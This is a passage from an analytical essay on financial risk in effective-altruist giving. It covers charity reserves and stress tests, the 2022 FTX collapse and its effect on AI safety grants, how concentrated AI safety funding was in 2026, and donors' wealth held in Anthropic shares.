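
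Charities have two disadvantages compared with hedge funds. LTCM's creditors rescued it because they expected to lose more if it defaulted, but a charity's peers have no investment in it to protect. The funds that kept their positions in August 2007 recovered much of their loss that Friday, while a research team whose members have taken other jobs may never form again. But one charity's closure can free staff and donors for others, provided the donors still have money to give.

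### Giving in 2008 and 2009

Charitable giving usually falls less than share prices in a recession. In 2008, American shares lost more than a third of their value and the assets of American foundations fell by roughly a sixth, but the foundations' grants fell by only a few percent in 2009. Total giving in the United States, most of which comes from individuals, fell by more than a tenth after inflation between 2007 and 2009.

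Foundations could keep their grants fairly steady because they normally spend only a small part of their assets each year. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5%, and many base their budgets on the average value of their assets over several years. Suppose a foundation pays 5% of its three-year average, and its assets fall from $100 million to $70 million and stay there. Its grants fall from $5 million to $4.5 million in the first year, $4 million in the second and $3.5 million in the third. Grants still fall by the full 30%, but grantees have two years to prepare. Foundations can also exceed the minimum to keep old commitments, though this leaves them less to spend later.

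This is somewhat reassuring for a typical charity, and it supports Favaloro's view that a market crash affects good causes slowly. It is less reassuring for a movement that relies on donations from a few founders, because national totals average over millions of households and many foundations with varied investments. A founder whose fortune is mostly in one company may see it fall much further than the market, and has no obligation to keep giving at the old rate.

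### Stress tests, exposure limits and reserves

A stress test estimates how an institution would fare under particular bad conditions. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, argued that the failures of risk models in 2007 and 2008 were a reason to put more emphasis on such tests. Loretan and English write that a test which assumes high volatility should also assume high correlations. They mention that the American bank Chase Manhattan used real price movements from earlier crises alongside scenarios of its own.

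A charity with five equal funders would lose 20% of its income if one of them left. But if three of the five hold mainly technology shares, the charity should also consider what would happen if all three cut back at once. It would lose 30% of its income if they halved their grants and 60% if they stopped. A funder can do the same for its whole field by asking how many of its grantees would turn to it for help in the same year and which of them it would save. Nobody can know how large a shock to imagine, so the exercise is mainly useful for finding out which losses would happen together and planning for them in advance.

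Banks also limit how much they will risk on any one customer or industry. These limits failed with LTCM because each firm restricted its own dealings with the fund, but none had an effective check on the fund's total borrowing. Similarly, a charity that lets no funder supply more than a quarter of its budget gets little protection if four of its funders own shares in the same company. It would be safer to treat them as one source. Funders can also limit the share of their own money in any one asset, or the share of a grantee's budget that they supply. The second kind of limit can do harm in a field with few donors, because a good project may get less money.

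Reserves help once the loss has happened. To keep spending at its usual rate, a charity needs a reserve, measured in months of spending, equal to the fraction of its income it loses multiplied by the number of months the loss lasts.

| Shock | Calculation | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant worth 40% of income arrives three months late | 0.4 × 3 | 1.2 months |
| A funder that supplies half of income cuts its grants by 30% for two years | 0.15 × 24 | 3.6 months |
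| A funder that supplies 60% of income leaves, and replacing it takes a year | 0.6 × 12 | 7.2 months |
| All funders cut their grants by 30% for two years | 0.3 × 24 | 7.2 months |
| All income stops, and the charity takes six months to close | 1 × 6 | 6 months, plus closing costs |

Three months of reserves will therefore cover late payments but not most recessions or the loss of a main funder. A charity willing to shrink can manage with less. If all its funders cut their grants by 30% and it reduces its spending to match after six months, it needs only 1.8 months of reserves. When the loss is permanent, reserves can only give it time to find new donors or close in an orderly way.

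Charities should also keep their reserves in assets that won't fall along with their donors' fortunes. If a charity held twelve months of reserves in the shares that made its donors rich, a 60% fall in those shares would leave it with less than five months. Cash or short-term bonds would earn less in good years but would still be available in a bad one.

Large reserves tie up money that could pay for work now. If ten charities with annual budgets of $1 million each kept six months of spending, $5 million would sit unused. A shared emergency fund can be much smaller, but like a single donor's rescue money, it runs short when all the charities need it at once. It makes sense for a shared fund to cover isolated shocks and for each charity to hold enough of its own money to survive the first months of a shock that hits them all.

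Funders can hold reserves on their grantees' behalf. Suppose a fund with $100 million gives away $10 million a year and keeps $20 million in short-term bonds. If shares earn five percentage points more than bonds, as Trammell assumes, this reserve costs $1 million a year in expected returns, or a tenth of the grants. In exchange, the fund can pay all its grants for two years after a crash without selling shares. If prices recover within that time, its grantees may never have to cut anything. Otherwise, they will still have to make cuts, but with two years' notice.

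## The FTX collapse as a test of the argument

In 2022, one of the effective altruism movement's two main sources of money lost about half its value and the other disappeared. These losses test premise 2, that each member's stake is small beside the community's total, and premise 3, that members' bets are largely independent.

### Two fortunes and many small donors

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors seemed likely to give about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, though he warned that this total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He attributed $22.5 billion to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna, and $16.5 billion to Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. All other donors accounted for about $7 billion.

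The FTX founders therefore held 36% of the expected money, and the two groups together held 85%. Even if every fortune had been equally volatile and independent of the rest, the total would have been only as well diversified as 2.7 fortunes of equal size. The FTX figure was also uncertain, because it relied on the price investors had paid in a private funding round. Todd noted that if the founders tried to sell a large part of their shares, the price would probably crash.

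Bankman-Fried's fortune kept growing after that. Forbes put it at $24 billion in mid-2022, when the movement's total was close to $50 billion, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. If he had given it all away, he would have supplied almost half the money. Premise 2 was false for him, and people could see this at the time. Before the collapse, Ugarte pointed out in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* that Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz accounted for more than 80% of the committed capital.

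Todd had also seen the problem with premise 3. He warned that the value of FTX could "easily fall 80%" in a market crash, and that the movement's money was tilted towards Facebook, FTX and cryptocurrency. He guessed that FTX shares were about five times as volatile as Facebook's. If so, and if the two large fortunes moved independently, FTX would account for 93% of the variance of their combined value. He advised other donors to hold less of anything that moved with these assets. This was good advice, but those donors had only $7 billion between them, much of it future gifts rather than savings, so they could have offset little of the risk in the other $39 billion.

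### The Future Fund's promises

The FTX Future Fund (2022) opened in late February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute as much as $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was its main donor, and three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made large contributions.

By mid-June the fund counted 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. The largest amounts were $34 million for effective altruism itself, $30 million for preventing and recovering from biological and other catastrophes, and $20 million for AI. AI had the most grants, 76, but only 15% of the money. AI came first in the fund's list of interests, but staff said the list was not in order of priority.

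The fund had spread its decisions widely. It funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, and it gave more than 100 people outside its staff their own budgets to recommend grants from. They were responsible for 168 of the 262 grants. They had different contacts and different views about which projects were promising, so their mistakes might well have averaged out. But the money for every grant depended on the same company.

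The fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. The fund evidently did not have enough in reserve to pay all its grants without FTX.

### What fell together in 2022

| Asset or fortune | Change over 2022 |
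|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large American companies | −19.4% |
| Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies | −33.1% |
| Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company | −64% |
| Open Philanthropy's available assets | About −50% |
| Bankman-Fried's fortune | $24 billion in mid-2022, almost nothing by December |

The figures for the two indexes come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) and the figure for Meta from Townhall (2022). In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy attributed much, but not all, of its own loss to the fall in Meta's share price. Cryptocurrencies also crashed in 2022, and Asana, a software company that Moskovitz co-founded, lost most of its value.

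Trammell concluded that 2022 was "more than bad luck", even leaving aside the fraud. Start-ups carry so much market risk that a movement that depends on their founders should expect its donors to have bad years together. One year is too little evidence to show how strong the correlation was, but Todd had described the movement's exposure in advance, so the explanation wasn't invented afterwards.

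FTX's failure can't have brought down the other fortune, because Meta's shares had already fallen from a peak of $382 to about $100 by late October, according to Fortune (2022). This order of events suggests a common cause. The cryptocurrency crash may have helped expose FTX, because missing deposits come to light when customers ask for their money back.

But part of Meta's fall was specific to the company, which had reported two disappointing quarters while spending heavily on virtual reality. If its shares had fallen only as much as the Nasdaq, they would have kept 67% of their value instead of 36%. One company's bad year would hardly have affected a movement with hundreds of donors in different companies, but here it added to the losses from the wider market.

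The table shows the combined effect of the two losses on Todd's 2021 estimate of $46.1 billion, assuming that everyone else's money stayed the same. The last two columns show how much an extra dollar would be worth to the movement compared with before the losses, for two values of η, which measures how fast returns diminish.

| Loss | Money left | η = 0.375 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's assets halve | $34.9 billion | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
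| The FTX fortune disappears | $29.6 billion | 1.18 times | 1.56 times |
| Both | $18.4 billion | 1.41 times | 2.51 times |

With logarithmic utility, a dollar that a small donor had kept safe was worth two and a half times as much after both losses. Trammell made the same point about a hypothetical endowment in safe bonds, arguing that it would have kept its value and done much more good after the crash. A commenter objected that US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% in 2022. The endowment would have needed cash or very short-term bonds to avoid a loss, but even 13% was much less than either large donor lost.

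Open Philanthropy then roughly doubled the good per dollar it required of grants in global health and wellbeing, to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50, which is some evidence about η. If the halving of its assets had been the only reason, this would correspond to an η of about 1, well above the 0.375 its own staff had estimated. The comparison is loose, because Open Philanthropy also mentioned other reasons and is only one of many funders in global health. But the doubling weakens a claim one of Wiblin's readers made in November 2022, that large changes in Open Philanthropy's funds had hardly moved this standard.

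### Effects on AI safety projects and careers

On the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the long-run future and includes AI safety. Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, explained that Open Philanthropy had more projects to choose from and less money than a year earlier, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them. It would honour its existing commitments and continue to make some urgent grants. The pause lasted until around the end of the year.

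To set its new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff then ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. They estimated how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last at least 20 to 50 years, and set the standard to fit that budget. Karnofsky (2023), *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reports that 40% of the money they had granted would clearly have met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under some conditions. Karnofsky's single best estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

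This comes closest to measuring what the shock did to the field, but it doesn't isolate FTX's effect. The rankings relied heavily on judgement and covered biosecurity and community building as well as AI. Karnofsky also attributed the higher standard partly to the growing number of people seeking grants. Open Philanthropy later estimated that the number of good longtermist opportunities had been growing by around 50% a year.

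Open Philanthropy's spending rose despite the higher standard. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, by Berger, reported that it recommended over $650 million of grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, although its assets lost almost half their value. It could do this because it spent only a small part of its capital each year. The market decline did force it to reduce its planned allocation to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million in mid-2022, well before FTX failed. Karnofsky expected funding for longtermist work to stay level or rise. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants had not yet increased much, so it had not replaced the Future Fund.

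Both the Future Fund's former staff and Open Philanthropy described grantees who had relied on money that never came. Both accounts come from people close to the events, and neither includes a total for the unpaid grants. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help and supported some of them.

Under Karnofsky's announcement, commenters disagreed about how far such help should go. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more for about a year, because the stranded projects had already passed one funder's checks and were under way. He also feared that future founders would avoid ambitious projects if they saw the movement abandon these ones. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had chosen the projects when money was plentiful, so some would not deserve support now and might never find another funder. He suggested three-month grants to help people move on. His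 proposal addresses much of the harm caused by the suddenness of a cut, without committing a smaller pool of money to every project a larger one had supported.

The evidence about people who had changed jobs is much weaker. The Future Fund had encouraged such moves, saying that it wanted to help professionals, academics and students "step away from their current line of work". In 2026, when many in the field expected a lot of money from Anthropic's staff, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that the fund had perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety, and that many people who were earning to give had left their jobs to start new organisations. A few months later, according to the commenter, the money was back at its old level, but far more people needed it.

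The commenter guessed, from memory rather than a count, that hundreds of people might have made costly decisions that were hard to reverse. The fund had made only 76 AI grants by mid-June, so a figure in the hundreds would have to include recipients of later grants, grantees' employees or people who moved in the hope of a grant. When a regular donor leaves a well-paid job to do AI safety research, the movement loses their donations and also needs to fund their work.

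### Fraud, concentration and correlation

FTX's failure involved fraud, for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023. We can't judge the portfolio argument by that fraud. Wiblin (2022) wrote in *My reaction to FTX*, on the day of the bankruptcy, that making risky trades with depositors' money without telling them is "grossly immoral", and would have been even if the trades had paid off. *Risk neutrality in EA*, though critical of the movement's views on risk, calls it a bit unfair to hold effective altruists directly responsible for the fraud.

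The concentration of the movement's money in two companies is, however, a fair objection to the argument. Even an honest FTX could have lost 80% of its value, as Todd warned. With Open Philanthropy's assets halved as well, that would have left $21.7 billion of his $46.1 billion, compared with $18.4 billion if the FTX fortune disappeared completely. FTX's customers would have been protected, but the movement would still have lost more than half of its expected money. If both groups had held the S&P 500 instead, $38.5 billion would have been left. On these rough figures, concentration did far more damage to the movement's finances than either the fraud or the fall in the general market.

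This comparison makes diversifying look easier than it was. The FTX founders could not have sold most of their shares at close to the official price. Moskovitz could sell Meta shares much more easily, since they trade every day on a large market. The FTX founders would also never have become so rich if they had owned a small piece of every company. The fraud may have inflated their fortune too, in which case part of the $16.5 billion never existed.

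A defender of the portfolio argument can say that founding a lawful company with the same odds would have been a reasonable bet. A commenter on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues distinguished between a venture that will probably become worthless but breaks no ethical rules and one that secretly breaks them to make more money. The portfolio argument could support only the first kind. If FTX had failed soon after Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, it would have harmed the movement very little.

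But this defends only the decision to start the company. By 2021 its shares were more than a third of the movement's expected money. This required no new bet, only keeping the shares as their value grew. People then hired staff and left jobs because they expected that money, so a failure would harm the movement much more than the loss of the founders' original stake. A failure also became a risk for people with no connection to FTX. A research group that had never applied to the Future Fund still faced Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher standard.

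None of this refutes the portfolio argument, which is conditional on its premises. By 2021 FTX no longer met premise 2, and donors' dependence on technology companies undermined premise 3. The mistake was applying the conclusion without checking whether the premises still held.

### What people said they learned

*Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, which Wiblin published two weeks after the bankruptcy, gave a reason for caution besides diminishing returns and correlated losses. A foundation that gambles its whole endowment and loses can leave the organisations it supports "stranded and half-finished", which can be worse than never having had the money to give.

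Wiblin said he had always believed that returns diminish at very large scales, but had not kept the danger of correlated risks in mind as much as he should have. His own organisation had published Todd's warning about correlated risks nine months before it released his interview with Bankman-Fried, but the advice that most people heard did not include it. Wiblin had also assumed that anyone handling more than $100 million would learn the case for caution from experience or from advisers. Bankman-Fried was handling far more than that and, judging by the interview, had not been persuaded.

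Some people still favoured very large bets. Misha Yagudin, the reader who had disagreed with Wiblin about the $15 billion gamble, suggested that a richer movement might one day buy a large stake in TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Wiblin answered that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion, about 100 times what he recalled donors spending on work aimed directly at AI alignment. The collapse of one company could not settle their disagreement, which was about how fast returns diminish.

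Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) advised movements not to announce that donors had committed $46 billion when some of the money might never arrive. It also noted that other prominent supporters, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had made their money in volatile industries.

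Open Philanthropy did change its behaviour in some ways. It kept its higher standard for longtermist grants, saying it wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era. Before the crash it had aimed to triple its 2021 giving by 2025, but it dropped its definite targets for 2024 and 2025. It also set its longtermist budget low enough that it could roughly double its spending before being on course to use up its capital within 20 years. Moskovitz kept selling Meta shares, which made Open Philanthropy less exposed to their price, but he had already been diversifying gradually, so this can't be counted as a lesson from FTX.

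By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had regained about half of what it lost in 2022, and the recovery came from the same source as the loss. The Future Fund's money was permanently lost, which left the movement more dependent on its remaining large donor. Applying the 2022 losses to Todd's figures raises the share of expected money from Moskovitz and Tuna from 49% to 61%, even though their fortune had halved.

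## How concentrated AI safety funding is and attempts to widen it

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna still paid for most AI safety work outside companies. Their grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A 2026 forecast on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, put that year's donations to AI safety non-profits at about $1.6 billion, with about $1.2 billion, or three quarters, coming through Coefficient Giving. The forecast was one person's estimate and came without a list of grants, but it can be checked against funders' own figures.

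### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) had predicted about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and additional grants from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. The forecast of $1.2 billion is plausible if it includes some of those other donors.

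Public records confirm only about half of the billion dollars. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by an online grant platform, found $287 million of 2026 grants on the pages of the two relevant Coefficient Giving funds. It also lists three large grants missing from those pages: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into the field. The total is about $527 million. The evidence for the rest is Coefficient Giving's own statements. Some commitments also cover several years, so grantees won't spend the full amount in 2026.

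The bulletin gives these figures for the field, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet founded | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
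| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 column adds up to $1.6 billion. The LessWrong forecast has the same total, but $0.4 billion of it comes from funders other than Coefficient Giving, compared with $0.6 billion in the table. The figures for these other funders are less certain. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers causes such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Every row would be smaller under a narrower definition of AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), which uses one,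 counts only $220 million for 2025.

These funders work in different ways. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Asia and Europe, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks part-time recommenders to divide up its money, which until 2026 came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academics. Among the smaller funders, Manifund gives individual "regrantors" their own budgets, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000.

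Government programmes are small compared with the largest private grants. The UK AI Security Institute shares the cost of its Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million, with foundations and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

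### The Herfindahl index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

H is 1 if a single funder supplies everything and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts, so 1/H is the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. A funder with a 75% share contributes 0.75² = 0.56 to H. The other 25% adds almost nothing if it comes from many small donors and 0.06 if it comes from one.

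| Figures used | Largest share | H | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong forecast for 2026 | 75% | 0.56–0.63 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Manifund, expected in 2026 | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| The same, if the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic give half as much as expected | 63% | 0.42 | 2.4 |

Manifund's grants database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, but nearly all of them are too small to affect the index.

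The index matters to the portfolio argument because it determines how far funders' separate misfortunes average out. If every funder's budget has the same volatility σ, as a percentage of its size, and any two have correlation r, the earlier formula for correlated bets applies with H in place of 1/n. The volatility of the field's income is then

σ · √[H + (1 − H)r].

If each funder's budget has a volatility (σ) of 50% and the budgets are independent, a funding concentration (H) of 0.33 gives the field's income a volatility of 29%. Ten equal funders would reduce it to 16%. If the budgets have a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 36% and 30%, so the extra funders help much less.

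Concentration also makes it harder for other funders to compensate when a large funder cuts back. If Coefficient Giving halved its grants, all the other funders in Manifund's 2026 column would together have to give 59% more to make up the difference. In 2025, they would have had to give 130% more.

### Grantmakers, donors and fortunes

All these calculations count grantmakers, the organisations that decide where money goes. Counting donors, or the fortunes their money comes from, can give different results.

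The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million of grants, about twice the upper end of its own estimate, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of this. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where fifteen evaluators advise several donors. Both bodies choose grants independently of Coefficient Giving, so they add to the number of grantmakers, but all three would lose funding if Moskovitz lost his money.

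Adding these gifts to Coefficient Giving's billion raises the couple's share of the 2026 total from 54% to 56%. But Longview and Astralis distribute money from many donors, and the index overstates concentration by counting each as a single donor. If those donors are all small, the two corrections almost cancel out, and H is still 0.33.

Whether to measure concentration by counting grantmakers, donors or sources of wealth depends on the risk. A grantmaker's mistaken research strategy can affect all the projects it funds, while a donor can change his mind or become involved in a scandal. A fall in share prices affects all donors whose fortunes depend on the same companies, even if they are otherwise unconnected.

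### What a dominant funder does to its grantees

FAR.AI, a research organisation, has several funders but probably received most of its 2025 funding from one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters. According to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave $28.7 million in September 2025, perhaps more than nine tenths of the total.

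This dependence can affect what grantees say and plan. One adviser to large donors recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is one anecdote, and self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves no record. Smaller funders can also punish speech. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a researcher's recommended grant because it objected to their public statements. But a grantee funded equally by several donors can survive offending one of them.

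A dominant funder's mistakes can also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to recognise that more capable AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. It says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of this work. Coefficient Giving's own technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The smaller fund could support a few projects in the meantime, but it could not have supplied the additional $111 million.

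Some funding gaps come from a funder's circumstances rather than its errors. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd listed work that Open Philanthropy was not funding or not fully funding. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, for example, and many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under American influence. Other work, such as research on whether digital minds could be sentient, fell outside its programme. When one funder supplies most of the money, such work has few other sources of funding.

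Small funders can also find projects early. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. The example shows that a small first grant can lead to a much larger one from a different funder, but Manifund picked it for a fundraising appeal, so it isn't evidence of how regrantors do on average.

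### What concentration makes easier

Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and Muehlhauser argues that its staff have learned from watching the results. They also see private information about grantees that an occasional donor would not. Its size also lets it employ specialists, and 43 of its 119 grant staff work in teams focused on AI.

It can also act fast. It approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute twelve days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, which saves time but gives individuals a lot of influence. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, which exceeds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole main round.

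With one large funder, charities write fewer applications and fewer people review them. The extra work created by having many funders is clearest for small grants. In 2026, 581 applicants competed for $1 million from grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, and 33 received money. If all 581 applied to ten such programmes, applicants and reviewers would repeat most of their work.

A single funder can also be slow to assess applicants because its staff are busy with other work. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why good organisations still lacked money when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders could distribute millions after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that some grantees were looking for other funders, whose money was scarcer, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were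 still waiting for staff to assess them. He added that his team spends much of its time planning and founding new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications. Another competent funder could still shorten the queue.

### Two Coefficient Givings or one twice as big

Many people expect employees and founders of AI companies to give away large sums starting in 2027. In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors asked whether this money would be better spent doubling the size of Coefficient Giving or creating a second organisation of the same size. He preferred a second organisation, and disclosed that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that might benefit if donors agreed with him.

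On Manifund's figures, either doubling Coefficient Giving or adding a second organisation would raise the 2026 total to about $2.9 billion. Doubling would give an H of 0.51, equivalent to two equal funders, while a second organisation would give 0.26, equivalent to nearly four. With a second organisation, grantees would have somewhere to go if the first left or rejected them. The two could also specialise, since assessing a $100,000 project takes different skills and schedules from assessing a $100 million one. He also doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments nearly tripled in 2026, so faster growth is possible, but the organisation says staff time is its main constraint.

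That shortage of staff is also an objection to his proposal, because a second organisation might hire its experienced grantmakers from the first. Beginners would probably make worse grants early on, and recruits from the same circle would share many of the first organisation's opinions. The two organisations would also have to talk regularly to avoid paying for the same project twice.

A more serious objection is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether the action happens. If a harmful project needs only one backer, each new funder makes it more likely to be funded. But each new funder also makes good projects more likely to be funded. Suppose every funder independently funds 5% of harmful projects and rejects 40% of good ones.

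| Independent funders | A harmful project gets money | A good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 15 | 54% | almost 0% |

Adding a second funder reduces the chance of missing a good project by 24 percentage points and raises the chance of backing a harmful one by five. Funders beyond the fifth add almost no benefit but keep raising the chance of backing a harmful project. If a harmful project does much more damage than a good one does good, even adding the second funder may be a mistake. The adviser replied that he wanted a handful of large funders that share their assessments, not hundreds acting alone, and that a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad idea. His reply is persuasive for ordinary research grants. For work that could cause serious harm, funders would need to share their objections before anyone pays, and sharing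 assessments makes their decisions less independent.

The case for a second grantmaker is stronger if its money comes from a different source. Two grantmakers that both relied on Moskovitz and Tuna would protect the field from bad judgement at either one, but not from a fall in the couple's wealth.

### Efforts to widen the donor base

Coefficient Giving has been trying to attract other donors, which is partly why it changed its name. It announced in a press release that its programmes would become funds that several donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its 2025 letter, it directed over $1 billion that year, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten.

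Little of this seems to have changed AI safety funding. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*, outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health. As late as October 2025, Coefficient Giving said that in AI it usually advised donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, because a policy group may need funders who share its politics or come from its country. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Good Ventures has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away so far.

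Pooled funds would bring in more donors but concentrate grant decisions further. If new donors gave $300 million for AI safety through Coefficient Giving, on top of all the funding in Manifund's 2026 column, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the money would fall from 56% to 48%, but Coefficient Giving's share of the grants would rise from 54% to 60%. Moskovitz's gifts to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, spread decisions among more people without adding a new source of money.

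In a 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. It had an interest in a high figure, and other funders have since expanded, but its reasons are credible. Good Ventures avoids some projects that others could fund, and many grantees want to get less than half their money from any one source. If a charity sets its limit at half, a dollar from a new donor lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. The limit also makes losses worse, because when another donor withdraws a dollar, the charity must either give up a dollar from Good Ventures or exceed the limit.

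Attempts to add funders have had mixed results. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund reports that this seems not to have happened. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, gave about $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a new Transformative AI Fund took its place.

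On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026, even though its own grants more than double. Other funders' giving rises by about $695 million, of which the OpenAI Foundation would supply $250 million. Part of the change may be an artefact, because the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has no 2025 figure for Astralis and compares past grants with planned ones. Its July edition observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that public interest in AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

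Much more money might not reduce concentration either. In the main scenario of Chuzeville's model, annual funding for AI safety, narrowly defined, rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. Anthropic's founders supply 54% of the new money and the OpenAI Foundation supplies the rest. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. If it came true, H would be 0.50, with the founders' shares in Anthropic counted as a single fortune. That is equivalent to two equal funders, compared with three in 2026. The model also has both sources gaining access to their money in the same year.

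## Safety money held in the shares of AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders and many of its employees plan to give away much of their wealth, and AI safety organisations hope to receive some of it. Nearly all of this wealth is in Anthropic shares. The other large source of new money, the OpenAI Foundation, owns shares in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

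Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $94 billion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026). It fell as low as $73.85 the following week and recovered to $106.45 by 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December it reached a record $123.18 before settling at about $120 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). That made the company worth nearly $2.2 trillion.

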